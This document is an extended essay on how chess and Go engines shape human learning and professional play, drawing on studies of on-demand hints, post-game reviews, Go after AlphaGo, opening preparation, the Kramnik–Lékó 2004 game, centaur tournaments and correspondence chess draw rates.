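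According to the study's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against an engine adjusted to their level. At certain critical positions, the platform announced that there was an optimal move but did not show it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed the choice or revealed and explained the missed move. The researchers also gave some participants, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation. They called this group "self-regulated" and the group without the button "system-regulated".

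After the 12 weeks, participants' performance without AI help had improved by 30 percent in the group with the button and by 64 percent in the group without it, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. These percentages are neither win rates nor Elo gains, and their size depends on the scale of the test. On a test of average centipawn loss, for example, a fall from 100 to 70 would be a 30 percent improvement and a fall from 100 to 36 a 64 percent improvement, but neither converts directly into rating points. The ranking of the two groups is therefore easier to interpret than the exact ratio between their improvements. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that a gap remained in follow-up tests weeks after the training ended.

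No randomly assigned group trained without AI. The researchers compared the participants with club players outside the study, who had no access to the platform, and Glessmer reports that these players learned less than either group. But the club players weren't randomly assigned, and they also missed the platform's practice games, quizzes and payments. The experiment is strong evidence that adding a best-move button to timed alerts reduces learning. It doesn't show how much the alerts themselves helped, or whether players with the button would have done better with no AI at all. It also doesn't show deskilling, because both groups played better at the end than at the start.

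A school experiment by an overlapping team comes closer to showing outright harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high school students access to GPT-4, a language model, while they practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access used it as a "crutch" and later did worse without it. A version with safeguards largely avoided the harm.

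Part of the gap in the chess experiment may have come from less practice, since the group with the button played 24 percent fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that would reduce a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. The group with the button gained only 30 percent, and the most likely explanation for the remaining difference is that players skipped the effort of working out moves.

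The pattern of requests supports this. Asking for help did the most harm in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or hopelessly difficult ones. This evidence is weaker than the main result because participants chose when to ask, and those who asked in manageable positions may have differed in other ways. Players with the button did better in training games at first, when it was supplying some of their moves, but the other group had caught up even in these games by the end.

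### Why players kept asking for the answer

Participants with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week. By the twelfth, they asked 11 times per game, revealing a move every three or four turns. They understood the drawback. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

The help came immediately, in the middle of a difficult position, while the harm appeared only in later games. Hamsa Bastani compares having the button available to keeping a jar of cookies in the kitchen and planning to eat just one. Each click probably did little harm on its own, which made the next one easy to excuse. The platform's leaderboard may have added to the temptation because it ranked players partly on performance. Many participants also said using the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding, which may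 be why they played fewer games.

When the researchers asked participants what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of the group with the button chose "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer reads this as a wish to have the temptation removed. That seems plausible, although some of them may have disliked all the tips, including the automatic alerts.

More motivated participants, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, lost less from having the button, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Playing strength did not reduce the loss, and advanced players came to over-rely on the button just as beginners did.

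### Reviewing games after they end

If the harm comes from seeing answers too early, reviewing a finished game should be safer. Lichess offers free reviews, in which Stockfish grades every move and shows what would have been better. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,251 people who played 403,010 games on the site against computer opponents of various strengths. They chose these games because Lichess records that someone requested a review but not who did, and in a game against a computer it was almost certainly the human.

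Players reviewed 15 percent of their games. They reviewed 21 percent of their wins but only 11 percent of their losses, although a loss usually contains more to correct. Riedl and Bogert found no average effect of the reviews on learning once they corrected for players' motivation. Players who used the reviews did seem to improve more, but motivated players review more games and also improve for other reasons.

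The correction depends on some debatable assumptions. It treats a player's first use of the feature as partly a matter of discovering it, but keen players probably discover it sooner. The study also followed each player for at most 50 games against bots, and those who reached 50 took 53 days on average. That is too short to rule out benefits from years of serious analysis.

Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players benefited more from the engine, whereas Gaessler and Piezunka found larger gains among weaker ones. The different settings help explain the different results. Players in the 1980s were often short of good opponents, and a machine helped most where such opponents were scarce. On Lichess everyone has access to opponents and an engine, so more depends on how a person uses them. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses, which takes some effort and a willingness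 to face one's mistakes.

### Go players with and without the new engines

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. No program had beaten a top professional until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. By late 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than every human player. Chess engines took decades to pass through the range of human strength, but this change in Go took less than two years, which makes a before-and-after comparison much sharper.

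*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the engine KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the study compared KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its own choice with the chance after the human move. The quality of professional play stayed comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the engine releases that followed.

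Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the change in games from 2015 to 2019. Before the engines became public, a professional's average move lowered the probability of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 percent. The rules forbid engines during professional matches, so players improved in unaided play. Players at all levels improved, but the young and the less skilled improved more.

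These studies still can't rule out other changes in the same years as explanations. South Korea's military service provides a comparison group. Men there must serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29, and professional Go players in service can enter at most one tournament a month and have little time or computing power to study with an engine. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used 1.3 million moves from January 2014 to March 2020 to compare players who were serving when the new programs arrived with players who were not. Players with access improved after the open-source engine Leela Zero came out in October 2017, while those in service showed no such improvement.

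In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier version of the study, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) estimate that over the first 50 moves by each player, those with access reduced their average loss by 0.28 percentage points more than those in military service. To check whether military service itself made the difference, they repeated the comparison for players who had served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, and found no significant effect. That estimate is imprecise, but even at the end of its range most favourable to this explanation, military service would account for only about a third of the 0.28 points.

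Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, the two groups differed by 0.08 points, which chance could easily explain. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's moves and began to improve when they could see an engine's reasoning through Leela Zero.

Leela Zero showed players the moves it was considering, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the sequence it predicted would follow. Players could also try their own move and see how the engine would punish it. The engine did not explain in words why a move was good, so what it displayed was reasoning only in a loose sense.

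The comparison also doesn't show that the display caused the difference. AlphaGo left a limited set of games, whereas Leela Zero could analyse any position, including those from a player's own losses. Professionals had also had another year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by then. The two estimates, 0.08 and 0.28, are so imprecise that their plausible ranges overlap widely. The timing suggests that being able to query an engine teaches players more than watching it play, but a direct test would require giving similar players the same engine with different displays.

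### Memorised moves and new ones

Professionals could have played better openings just by memorising the engine's recommendations, so Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. Move quality still rose after 2016 when they excluded the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games had, by move 21, reached a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the database contained. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's recommendations improved too.

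These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out memorised local sequences. A Go board is large, and a professional can learn a sequence for one corner and reuse it when the rest of the board looks completely new. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation.

They also propose that engines improved play by encouraging players to try new moves. In each game they identified the first move that made the sequence historically new, and found that it came earlier after 2016 than the previous trend would predict. The quality of these new moves changed as well:

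| Average quality, in percentage points of winning probability | Before the engines | After the engines |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the engines, a player's move off familiar paths was 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse. Professionals had become much better at innovating, or had found better innovations with an engine at home. However, there is only one such move per game, so its extra improvement can directly explain very little of the overall rise. It could matter more if new moves led players into positions that they handled better, but the study does not establish whether they did.

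Beyond the opening, the evidence of learning is weaker. In the Korean data, players improved mostly in their first 50 moves of a game and showed no visible gain from move 51 to move 140. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains early in the game. One explanation is that middlegame positions vary so much that lessons from one game rarely apply to the next.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of positions professionals are willing to enter by measuring "strategic tension". Tension is high when many unsettled groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights. In professional games, it was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose faster from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. AlphaGo came too late to have started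 this rise, but it may have sped it up.

Modern professionals sustain nearly as much tension as Leela Zero does in its games. But in balanced positions, their error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the error rates of the tournament engines in the comparison seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues tentatively infer that people have learned to play more complex positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

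## How professionals came to rely on engines before the game

Chess professionals use engines mainly for the early part of the game, which is also the part where Go professionals improved most (their first 50 moves). Opening preparation can be most of the work in a chess match. After a match against former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, the grandmaster Teimour Radjabov said "Almost all of the play was at home", according to Chess in Translation.

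### From the engine's file to the first unaided move

Top players prepare with a team of other strong players, known as seconds. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) names the Uzbek grandmaster Nodirbek Abdusattorov as one of Javokhir Sindarov's helpers. Sindarov is challenging Gukesh Dommaraju for the world title in a 14-game match that began on 24 November 2026. For his 2004 title match, Kramnik and his seconds rented a house near Monaco and brought a chef.

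The team first chooses openings. People still make this decision because it depends on what the opponent usually plays, what he has probably studied, and whether a draw would be a good result. Kramnik chose to open with his king's pawn in his games with White in that match, although he had played this way for only a few years and knew it was risky. He told an interviewer that he wanted to keep developing as a player.

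The seconds then run an engine on the chosen opening. At the highest level, they rent cloud computers for this, according to *How computers changed the world of chess* (Kelemen, 2025). The engine ranks the moves in a position, and the seconds step forward along the branches they consider likely. They can't follow every branch. If the opponent has two sensible replies at each of ten moves, there are 2^10, or 1,024, lines to check, and with three replies there are 59,049. Some lines lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but someone still has to decide which branches to analyze and when to stop.

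The player then memorises the result. TechSpot puts the memorised part at 10 to 20 moves for most masters, but it can be longer. At the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger for the world title, Sindarov and Anish Giri followed an earlier game until Sindarov played a new move on move 24, according to Lichess. Lichess also reported that Giri and Wei Yi seemed to be out of their preparation by move 13 of their game there. Players can also forget what they memorised. After beating Fabiano Caruana at the same event, Sindarov thanked his seconds and said he had been lucky to have gone over that very line before the game, according to *Sindarov Takes Down Caruana To Grab Sole Lead; Giri Beats Esipenko*.

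One player usually runs out of memorised moves before the other and has to calculate unaided, which uses up time, while the opponent still plays quickly from memory. According to ChessBase, Caruana had 48 seconds left when he resigned against Sindarov on move 36, and Sindarov had 42 minutes. FIDE's *Javokhir Sindarov records third win as Anna Muzychuk moves into joint lead* (2026) credits the win to Sindarov's opening preparation.

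Better preparation does not always win, though. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) reports that Sindarov admitted Gukesh had out-prepared him in the third game of their title match, which still ended in a draw. The better-prepared player can also be the one in trouble once the prepared moves run out. The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls repeatedly accepting the engine's top move "hitting spacebar", after the keyboard shortcut. A player who prepares this way looks strong while the opponent follows the prepared moves, but may not understand the position well enough to punish a different move.

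### Kramnik against Lékó, 2004

The best-known failure of computer preparation came in the eighth game of Kramnik's 2004 match against the Hungarian grandmaster Péter Lékó, with the score level at 3½ each. Kramnik had White and allowed the Marshall Attack, an opening in which Black gives up a pawn to attack White's king.

Chess players write a move as a piece letter and a square, with N for the knight, no letter for a pawn, "x" for a capture and "+" for a check. Three dots mark a move by Black, so 25...Qd3 means Black moved the queen to d3 on move 25.

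ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004) and The New York Sun's *Homework* print the same 32 moves for the game between Kramnik and Lékó. Lékó spent 50 minutes on his 16th move because he suspected a prepared trap, while Kramnik moved quickly. The critical moves were 22.axb5 Bd3 23.Qf2 Re2 24.Qxe2 Bxe2 25.bxa6. Kramnik had given up his queen for a rook, but he had three more pawns than Lékó, and one of them was two steps from becoming a queen.

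Lékó replied 25...Qd3, after which White is lost. Kramnik tried 26.Kf2, and Lékó gave up a bishop and then a knight to expose the white king and win the rook in the corner. Kramnik resigned six moves later. According to the Sun's analysis, Kramnik could still have forced a draw by repetition with 23.Qd1.

The accounts from 2004 and 2005 don't support the story people often tell, that someone switched off an engine too early. In Kelemen's version, Kramnik's team did not let the computer run long enough, while Lékó's team ran theirs for longer and arrived knowing that Black was winning. But in ChessBase's translated interview *What did Vladimir say?* (2004), Kramnik says that Lékó found everything at the board, and ChessBase's report on the day of the game gives the same account.

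Kramnik doesn't say in either account how long the engine ran, and it may have spent almost no time on this line. His team had studied a different 22nd move, 22.Ne4, and found 22.axb5 just before leaving for the game. In the 2004 interview he says they had no time to study it. In a longer interview in ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik* (2005), he says they did some analysis and White seemed better, but "there was very little time to check it".

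While Lékó was thinking about his 21st move, Kramnik also noticed the refutation, 25...Qd3, but judged that it led only to perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. He reasoned that his team had "probably" checked the position with a computer, which would have shown if it were lost. Lékó had less than 20 minutes left, so Kramnik decided to play 22.axb5 at once to give him no time to think.

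### What an unfinished search leaves out

The Sun concluded that the position was too complicated for a computer. But the commentator Mig Greengard wrote after the game that the engine Fritz found the refutation in 20 seconds, though one long variation confused it for a few minutes. He wondered how a world champion's team could have missed the refutation.

Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, suggested that the team may have stopped a few moves too early. White's next moves looked forced, so there seemed to be no reason to play through them and let the engine search again. The engine would have had to search much deeper from the earlier position to find the refutation. The table follows the variation in which White pushes the pawn with 26.a7, and counts material using the usual values of nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook, and three for a bishop or knight.

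| Single moves after 22.axb5 | Position | Material balance for White |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | White has just played 25.bxa6 | −1 |
| 16 | White has just made a new queen, with check | +9 |
| 23 | Black gives checkmate | Irrelevant |

A program that stopped after 16 moves and counted the pieces would put White nine pawns ahead, seven moves before White is checkmated. Real engines extend their search for checks and captures, so Fritz would not have stopped at exactly this point, but searching deeper takes much longer. If Greengard's 20 seconds applied to the position after 25.bxa6, and each additional move doubled the search time, an engine starting seven moves earlier, before 22.axb5, would need 20 × 2^7 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

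An engine's score therefore describes only the search it has completed so far. Kramnik took the lack of a warning to mean that the position was safe. That would have been reasonable if he had known that the engine had examined it for long enough, but he did not know whether the engine had examined it at all. If his file had recorded the positions searched and the time spent on each, he could have seen that 22.axb5 was largely unchecked. Feist also suggested that the team may have found the problem and Kramnik may have forgotten the correct move, but this does not fit Kramnik's own accounts.

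The game is poor evidence that a human can out-think an engine, though it is sometimes taken as proof. It isn't clear that any engine had rated the losing line as sound after a proper search. Lékó refuted a hurried human decision that seemed to rest on computer analysis.

### Surprise lines in recent Candidates tournaments

Engines and rented computers have since become so strong that such holes are much rarer in the main openings. The new problem is that both players can look up the same moves and reach the same equal position. According to TechSpot, Doggers, who reported on Stockfish 12, told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting clear advantages from the opening and were now "going for surprises".

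The team still uses the engine, but now to look for playable moves that the opponent has probably not studied closely. The opponent's file probably covers the engine's first choice in great depth and its third choice only thinly. If the third choice is only slightly worse, it may be the better practical move, because the opponent has to work out a reply while the player who chose it is still relying on memorized preparation. Kelemen says top players choose such moves as late as 20 moves into a game.

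At the 2024 Candidates, the 18-year-old Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most studied openings, with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. Lékó, who was commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out replies at the board and lost. In another game at the event, Hikaru Nakamura chose a little-studied branch of a mainstream opening and drew. Praggnanandhaa tried a similar approach against Giri in the first round in 2026 with the Grand Prix Attack, a set-up for White that engines don't rate highly. Perel, in *Did Sindarov Solve Chess?*, recommends this approach to amateurs, though he also sells courses on the opening.

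These examples are not enough to tell whether surprises work, because commentators remember the ones that succeed. The ninth game of the 2026 title match is a counterexample. Gukesh, two points behind, chose the Modern Defence with Black to create winning chances. According to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026), it was the most error-filled game of the match so far, but Sindarov got the winning chances and missed them before the game was drawn. A fair test would compare the results of every surprise players tried with what their ratings predicted.

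### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

Surprise lines rest on the idea that a position an engine scores as level can still be harder for one side to play. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, tested this with games from Lichess. He selected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search, and that players had reached a combined 16.1 million times in October 2025.

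For each position, Park calculated a skew, the difference between White's average score and the score predicted from the players' ratings and the time control. If the predicted score is 0.51 and White averages 0.54, the skew is +0.03. Any position will show some skew by luck, so he randomly divided the accounts into two groups and measured each position's skew separately in each group. He also compared positions only with others from the same opening family, so that an opening that generally favors White would not produce the result.

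The skews were repeatable. A position that was 4 percentage points better for White than its family average in one group was, on average, about 2.8 points better in the other, a slope of 0.69. Correcting for measurement noise brings the slope close to 1. The pattern also held eight months later, in June 2026, even among accounts that did not appear in the October data.

Most of the skews are small, with a median of about 1.8 percentage points. On the Lichess curve that converts engine scores into winning chances, this means the typical engine-equal position favours one side by about 20 centipawns, or a fifth of a pawn. In 71 positions the skew was at least 5 points (roughly half a pawn) in the same direction in both groups, and in four it was more than 10 points. The conversion to pawns is rough because Lichess based the curve on players rated around 2300, and most people in Park's data are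 weaker.

Thinking times are separate evidence that one side has the harder task. After adjustment for the time control and move number, players on the favoured side of positions with large, repeatable skews took about 2.5 seconds to move, and players on the other side took 4.2. In comparable positions with little skew, players took 3.2 seconds. If both sides had found the skewed positions complicated, both would have slowed down.

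Park does not claim that the positions cause the skews. Players choose their openings, and those who aim for a particular position may know it better than their opponents or be better at that type of game than their rating suggests. Comparing positions within an opening family removes only part of this problem. Park has planned an experiment that would remove the rest by assigning players to positions at random.

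The study also covers popular positions in mostly fast online games, while surprise lines in the Candidates are rare positions in slow games between professionals. It supports the claim that one side can have a practical advantage in a position the engine scores as zero, but it doesn't show that grandmasters gain from unfamiliarity. The skews were only slightly smaller among players rated above 1800 than among those below 1500, and Park warns that stronger players' higher draw rate could alone explain this difference.

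A player can also use the same reasoning without preparation. In the last round of Norway Chess 2025, Caruana was short of time and could not find the winning move against Gukesh. He played a pawn move that the engine marked as a serious error, knowing that it probably allowed a draw but that Gukesh had only seconds to respond. Gukesh made a mistake and lost. Caruana said afterwards that the move would not have worked if Gukesh had had 30 seconds.

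### Chess960 as a test of dependence

Chess960, also called freestyle chess, limits preparation more directly by shuffling the pieces on each player's back row before the game, with the same arrangement for both sides. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks. These rules allow 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to memorise 20 moves of theory for each.

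Carlsen has become the format's best-known advocate. He had drawn all 12 slow games of his 2018 title match against Caruana. After defending the title again in 2021, he declined to play another title match, citing a lack of motivation.

If professionals depend on opening preparation, they should play worse when Chess960 takes it away. There is little evidence on how much worse the elite play in it, and tournament results alone can't show this, because results, like ratings, stay the same when everyone gets worse by the same amount. A player who is rated 2750 in standard chess but performs at 2700 in Chess960 against the same opponents depends more than those opponents do on something that standard chess provides, but the difference doesn't show how much all of them depend on it.

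Measuring the shared loss requires grading moves. The first 15 moves of a Chess960 game are better compared with the moves a player makes in a standard game just after leaving preparation, in positions of similar difficulty and with similar time on the clock. Comparing them with the first 15 moves of a standard game would be misleading, since an engine may have supplied most of those. Difficulty has to be measured separately, because the engine's score is a poor guide to it. In Barthelemy's study of Chess960 starting positions, which Park discusses, the engine's evaluation was only weakly related to a measure of how complex the decisions were.

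Even if professionals played much worse in Chess960, that would not show that engines had made them dependent. Players memorised openings long before computers, and they also know from experience where the pieces belong in a normal game. Chess960 takes away both kinds of knowledge along with the engine's moves. To isolate the effect of engines, researchers would have to compare players who prepare heavily with them to equally strong players who don't, and almost all top players do.

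Fast games from the standard starting position are a weaker test. TechSpot notes that preparation counts for less in them because players make more errors later on. Carlsen has held world titles at slow, rapid and blitz speeds, so his strength doesn't come from preparation alone. But he is an exceptional player who concentrates on the formats he prefers, so his results are a poor guide to how other professionals would manage.

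### Whether engines make players more alike

Players who all consult the same program may end up playing the same way. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Masters* that many chess professionals have warned of this, and say their survey of expert players at 18 universities in 10 countries supports the concern. Such a survey measures players' beliefs about styles rather than the styles themselves.

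Their paper also contains a way to measure differences in how grandmasters choose moves. They trained small language models on the games of ten leading grandmasters, one for each player, to predict that player's next move. If a model trained on Carlsen's games predicts his other games better than it predicts Nakamura's, it has learned something particular to Carlsen. If all grandmasters chose their moves in the same way, it would predict both players' moves equally well.

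Frisoni and colleagues say that these elite players' styles largely overlap, and that earlier methods of recognising players by their moves had succeeded only with large groups of amateurs. The overlap fits the worry about uniformity, but it may simply arise because strong players tend to find the same move when a position has only one good one, with or without an engine. All ten grandmasters also played much or all of their careers with computers, so the comparison cannot show whether champions differed more before engines arrived.

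The opposing view is that engines have widened the choice of openings. A player's second can now check in an evening whether a neglected line is playable, which makes it less risky to try. The 2026 Candidates games mentioned above, for example, include the Grand Prix Attack and Wei Yi's mixture of the Bishop's Opening and the Vienna, neither of them a standard choice at this level. The best quantitative evidence against uniformity comes from another game, Go, where professionals began to leave known sequences earlier after the new engines appeared.

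Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. If ten players who each specialised in a different opening all learned the other nine and switched between them, the tournament would have the same variety of games, but the opening would no longer reveal who was playing. Kelemen describes a change like this among top players, where specialists have disappeared because opponents can prepare too well for a narrow repertoire. To find out whether it has happened, researchers would need to measure how varied the openings are across all elite games, and how well a player's choices distinguish him from his rivals, from before 1997 to the present.

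## When a human partner stopped helping the engine

In ordinary chess, players may use engines to prepare but not during the game. A few competitions also allow engines during play, so a person and an engine choose the moves together as a team, known as a centaur. These events provide evidence on whether, and until roughly when, a person could improve the play of a stronger machine.

A simple measure of the human contribution is the team's score minus the score of the same engine playing alone against the same opponents:

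human contribution = team's average score − engine's average score

If an engine averages 0.55 points per game alone and 0.60 with a partner, the partner adds 0.05 points per game, or one point every 20 games. This is equivalent to about 36 Elo points. A partner who overrules good moves lowers the score. For a fair comparison, the team and the lone engine need the same hardware and thinking time, and they need to play many games. If half the games are draws, each would have to play about 400 before a difference of 0.05 reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

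### Kasparov and Topalov in León

Kasparov promoted chess played with computer help as "advanced chess" a year after losing to Deep Blue. In June 1998 he played a six-game match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, and both could call up an engine with a mouse click.

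Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess* that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month before the León match. The usual account is that the León match ended 3–3 and that the engines cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. The Independent reported instead that Kasparov had won, and called the match an "utterly futile exercise". The two results would be consistent if Kasparov won a tie-break after a 3–3 draw.

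The 3–3 score doesn't show what the humans contributed, because both players had engines and no engine played alone. It fits the idea that engines narrow the gap between two people, but six games are too few to establish that.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

The best-known centaur result comes from the first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, held online in June 2005 and open to any combination of people and machines. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the $10,000 first prize under the name ZackS. Cramton had a US rating of 1685. Stephen gave his own as 1381, while ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) put it at 1398.

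People often cite the story in arguments about AI and work, usually in Kasparov's version. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes him as saying that the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers made up for their grandmaster opponents' better understanding of chess. Reports from the time support part of this account but make the result look less decisive.

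In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2½ to 1½, with one win and three draws. The other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters with computers. A few days before the final, ChessBase had concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. If Dobrov had won the last game, the match would have gone to a tie-break, and that conclusion might have stood.

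ZackS also outlasted Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both Hydra entries, running on 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated in the main section. Outlasting them is weaker evidence of ZackS's strength than beating them in a match would be.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and mainly used two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked about three candidates, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner then explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain types of position. They also tried to find what the engines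 missed because of the horizon effect, an engine's inability to detect anything beyond the depth of its search.

Their one win in the final owed a lot to opening preparation, which Kasparov's version leaves out. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games, and he had found the strong move 16.f6 in a correspondence game months earlier. When he played it, ZackS had two minutes more than at the start because of the seconds added after each move, while Dobrov had used some of his hour. They later used this time advantage to explore plans. On move 23 they rejected the move that nearly all their engines preferred and played one that drew Dobrov's queen to a worse square. The win doesn't prove that their move was better than the engines' choice, but analysis with a modern engine could check this.

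In an earlier match they misjudged a complicated position and nearly lost, and in the next game they missed the best continuation after an argument. They blamed the short time limit for some of these problems. According to ChessBase, Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth freestyle event under another name, so the 2005 win was probably not just luck.

### Engines and teams in the same tournament

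The later freestyle events come closer to measuring the human contribution, because some engines entered without human help. Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, played in the 2006 event and covered it in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006). The winning team belonged to Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka. Nickel reports that Rajlich's team scored 6½ points in the eight-round main section. Three copies of Rybka playing without human help scored 5½ each, the same as a grandmaster and the reigning freestyle champion.

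A lead of one point over eight games would mean the human added 0.125 points per game if everything else were equal. But the teams and engines probably faced different opponents, and Rajlich may have had a better version of his own program. He was also the top scorer among many entrants, and the top scorer in a short event usually owes the result partly to luck.

The sixth event, in 2007, had 112 entrants. A 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, won the qualifier (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished sixth in the ten-player final, which Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

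The two results are compatible, since the best teams could still outscore a powerful machine even if a typical team did worse than it. Both comparisons are rough because the machine ran on 32 processors, far more than most private entrants would have had. With the same hardware, a typical team might have closed the gap, and the best teams might have widened their lead.

### Whether good chess players made good partners

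Krakowski and colleagues collected games from all the official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017, along with the same people's ordinary tournament games from 2000 onwards. They followed 112 FIDE-registered players with an average rating slightly above 1800. In the engine tournaments, people selected and tuned the programs but did not choose moves.

| Format | Games | Draws | Average length (single moves) |
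|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4,929 | 39% | 80 |
| Human-machine teams | 905 | 54% | 100 |
| Engines alone | 122 | 77% | 140 |

In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In team games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the chance of losing by only about two percentage points. Krakowski and colleagues conclude that engines made ordinary chess skill obsolete in these tournaments.

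That is slightly too strong. In the 499 team games where they could also adjust for engine strength, the same 183 points were associated with about 25 percent lower odds of losing rather than drawing, compared with about 52 percent in ordinary games. Their statistical test favoured no meaningful effect, but the results are also compatible with a modest one, in which a good player helps the team avoid losses without helping it win.

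Some people were consistently better than others at playing with an engine. Krakowski and colleagues rated players on their earlier results in these centaur games. A player whose centaur rating was one standard deviation higher was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Players' centaur ratings were unrelated to their ordinary chess ratings. The researchers also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of the 12 had studied computing or data science, and the six with official chess ratings averaged only 1994.

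These differences do not show that the successful partners improved on their engines. People could also raise their centaur rating by choosing a good program or building a better opening database, and the engine would keep both advantages if it played alone. Someone who never overruled the engine could also earn a high rating if other people lost points by overruling theirs.

The study can't show when human partners stopped helping engines, because teams and engines played in separate tournaments. The average score within each format is 0.5 by definition, so the difference between the two averages is zero whatever people contribute. The higher draw rate among lone engines doesn't show it either, because people may have created winning chances or made mistakes, and the engine tournaments began only in 2014, when the programs were stronger.

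Strong players also left the format, and the average rating in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that they left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage. The researchers found much the same results when they looked only at 2005 to 2008.

### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players once sent their moves by post and now use a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely. The American correspondence league CCLA lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

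| Final | Years | Draws | Games | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 | 85 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 | 120 | 36% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 | 136 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 101 | 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 120 | 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 | 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 121 | 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 | 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 | 136 | 93% |

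The last two rows make winning look easier than it was. The only ten wins in the 33rd final were awarded because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who received them drew all their other games and shared the title.

In the 32nd final, the last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games. A poster in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have given up for reasons unrelated to the chess. At least 116 of the other 120 games, or about 97 percent, were draws.

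The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players and 105 scheduled games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54 percent of the games, or about 57, had finished, all in draws.

### Why a draw can hide a better player

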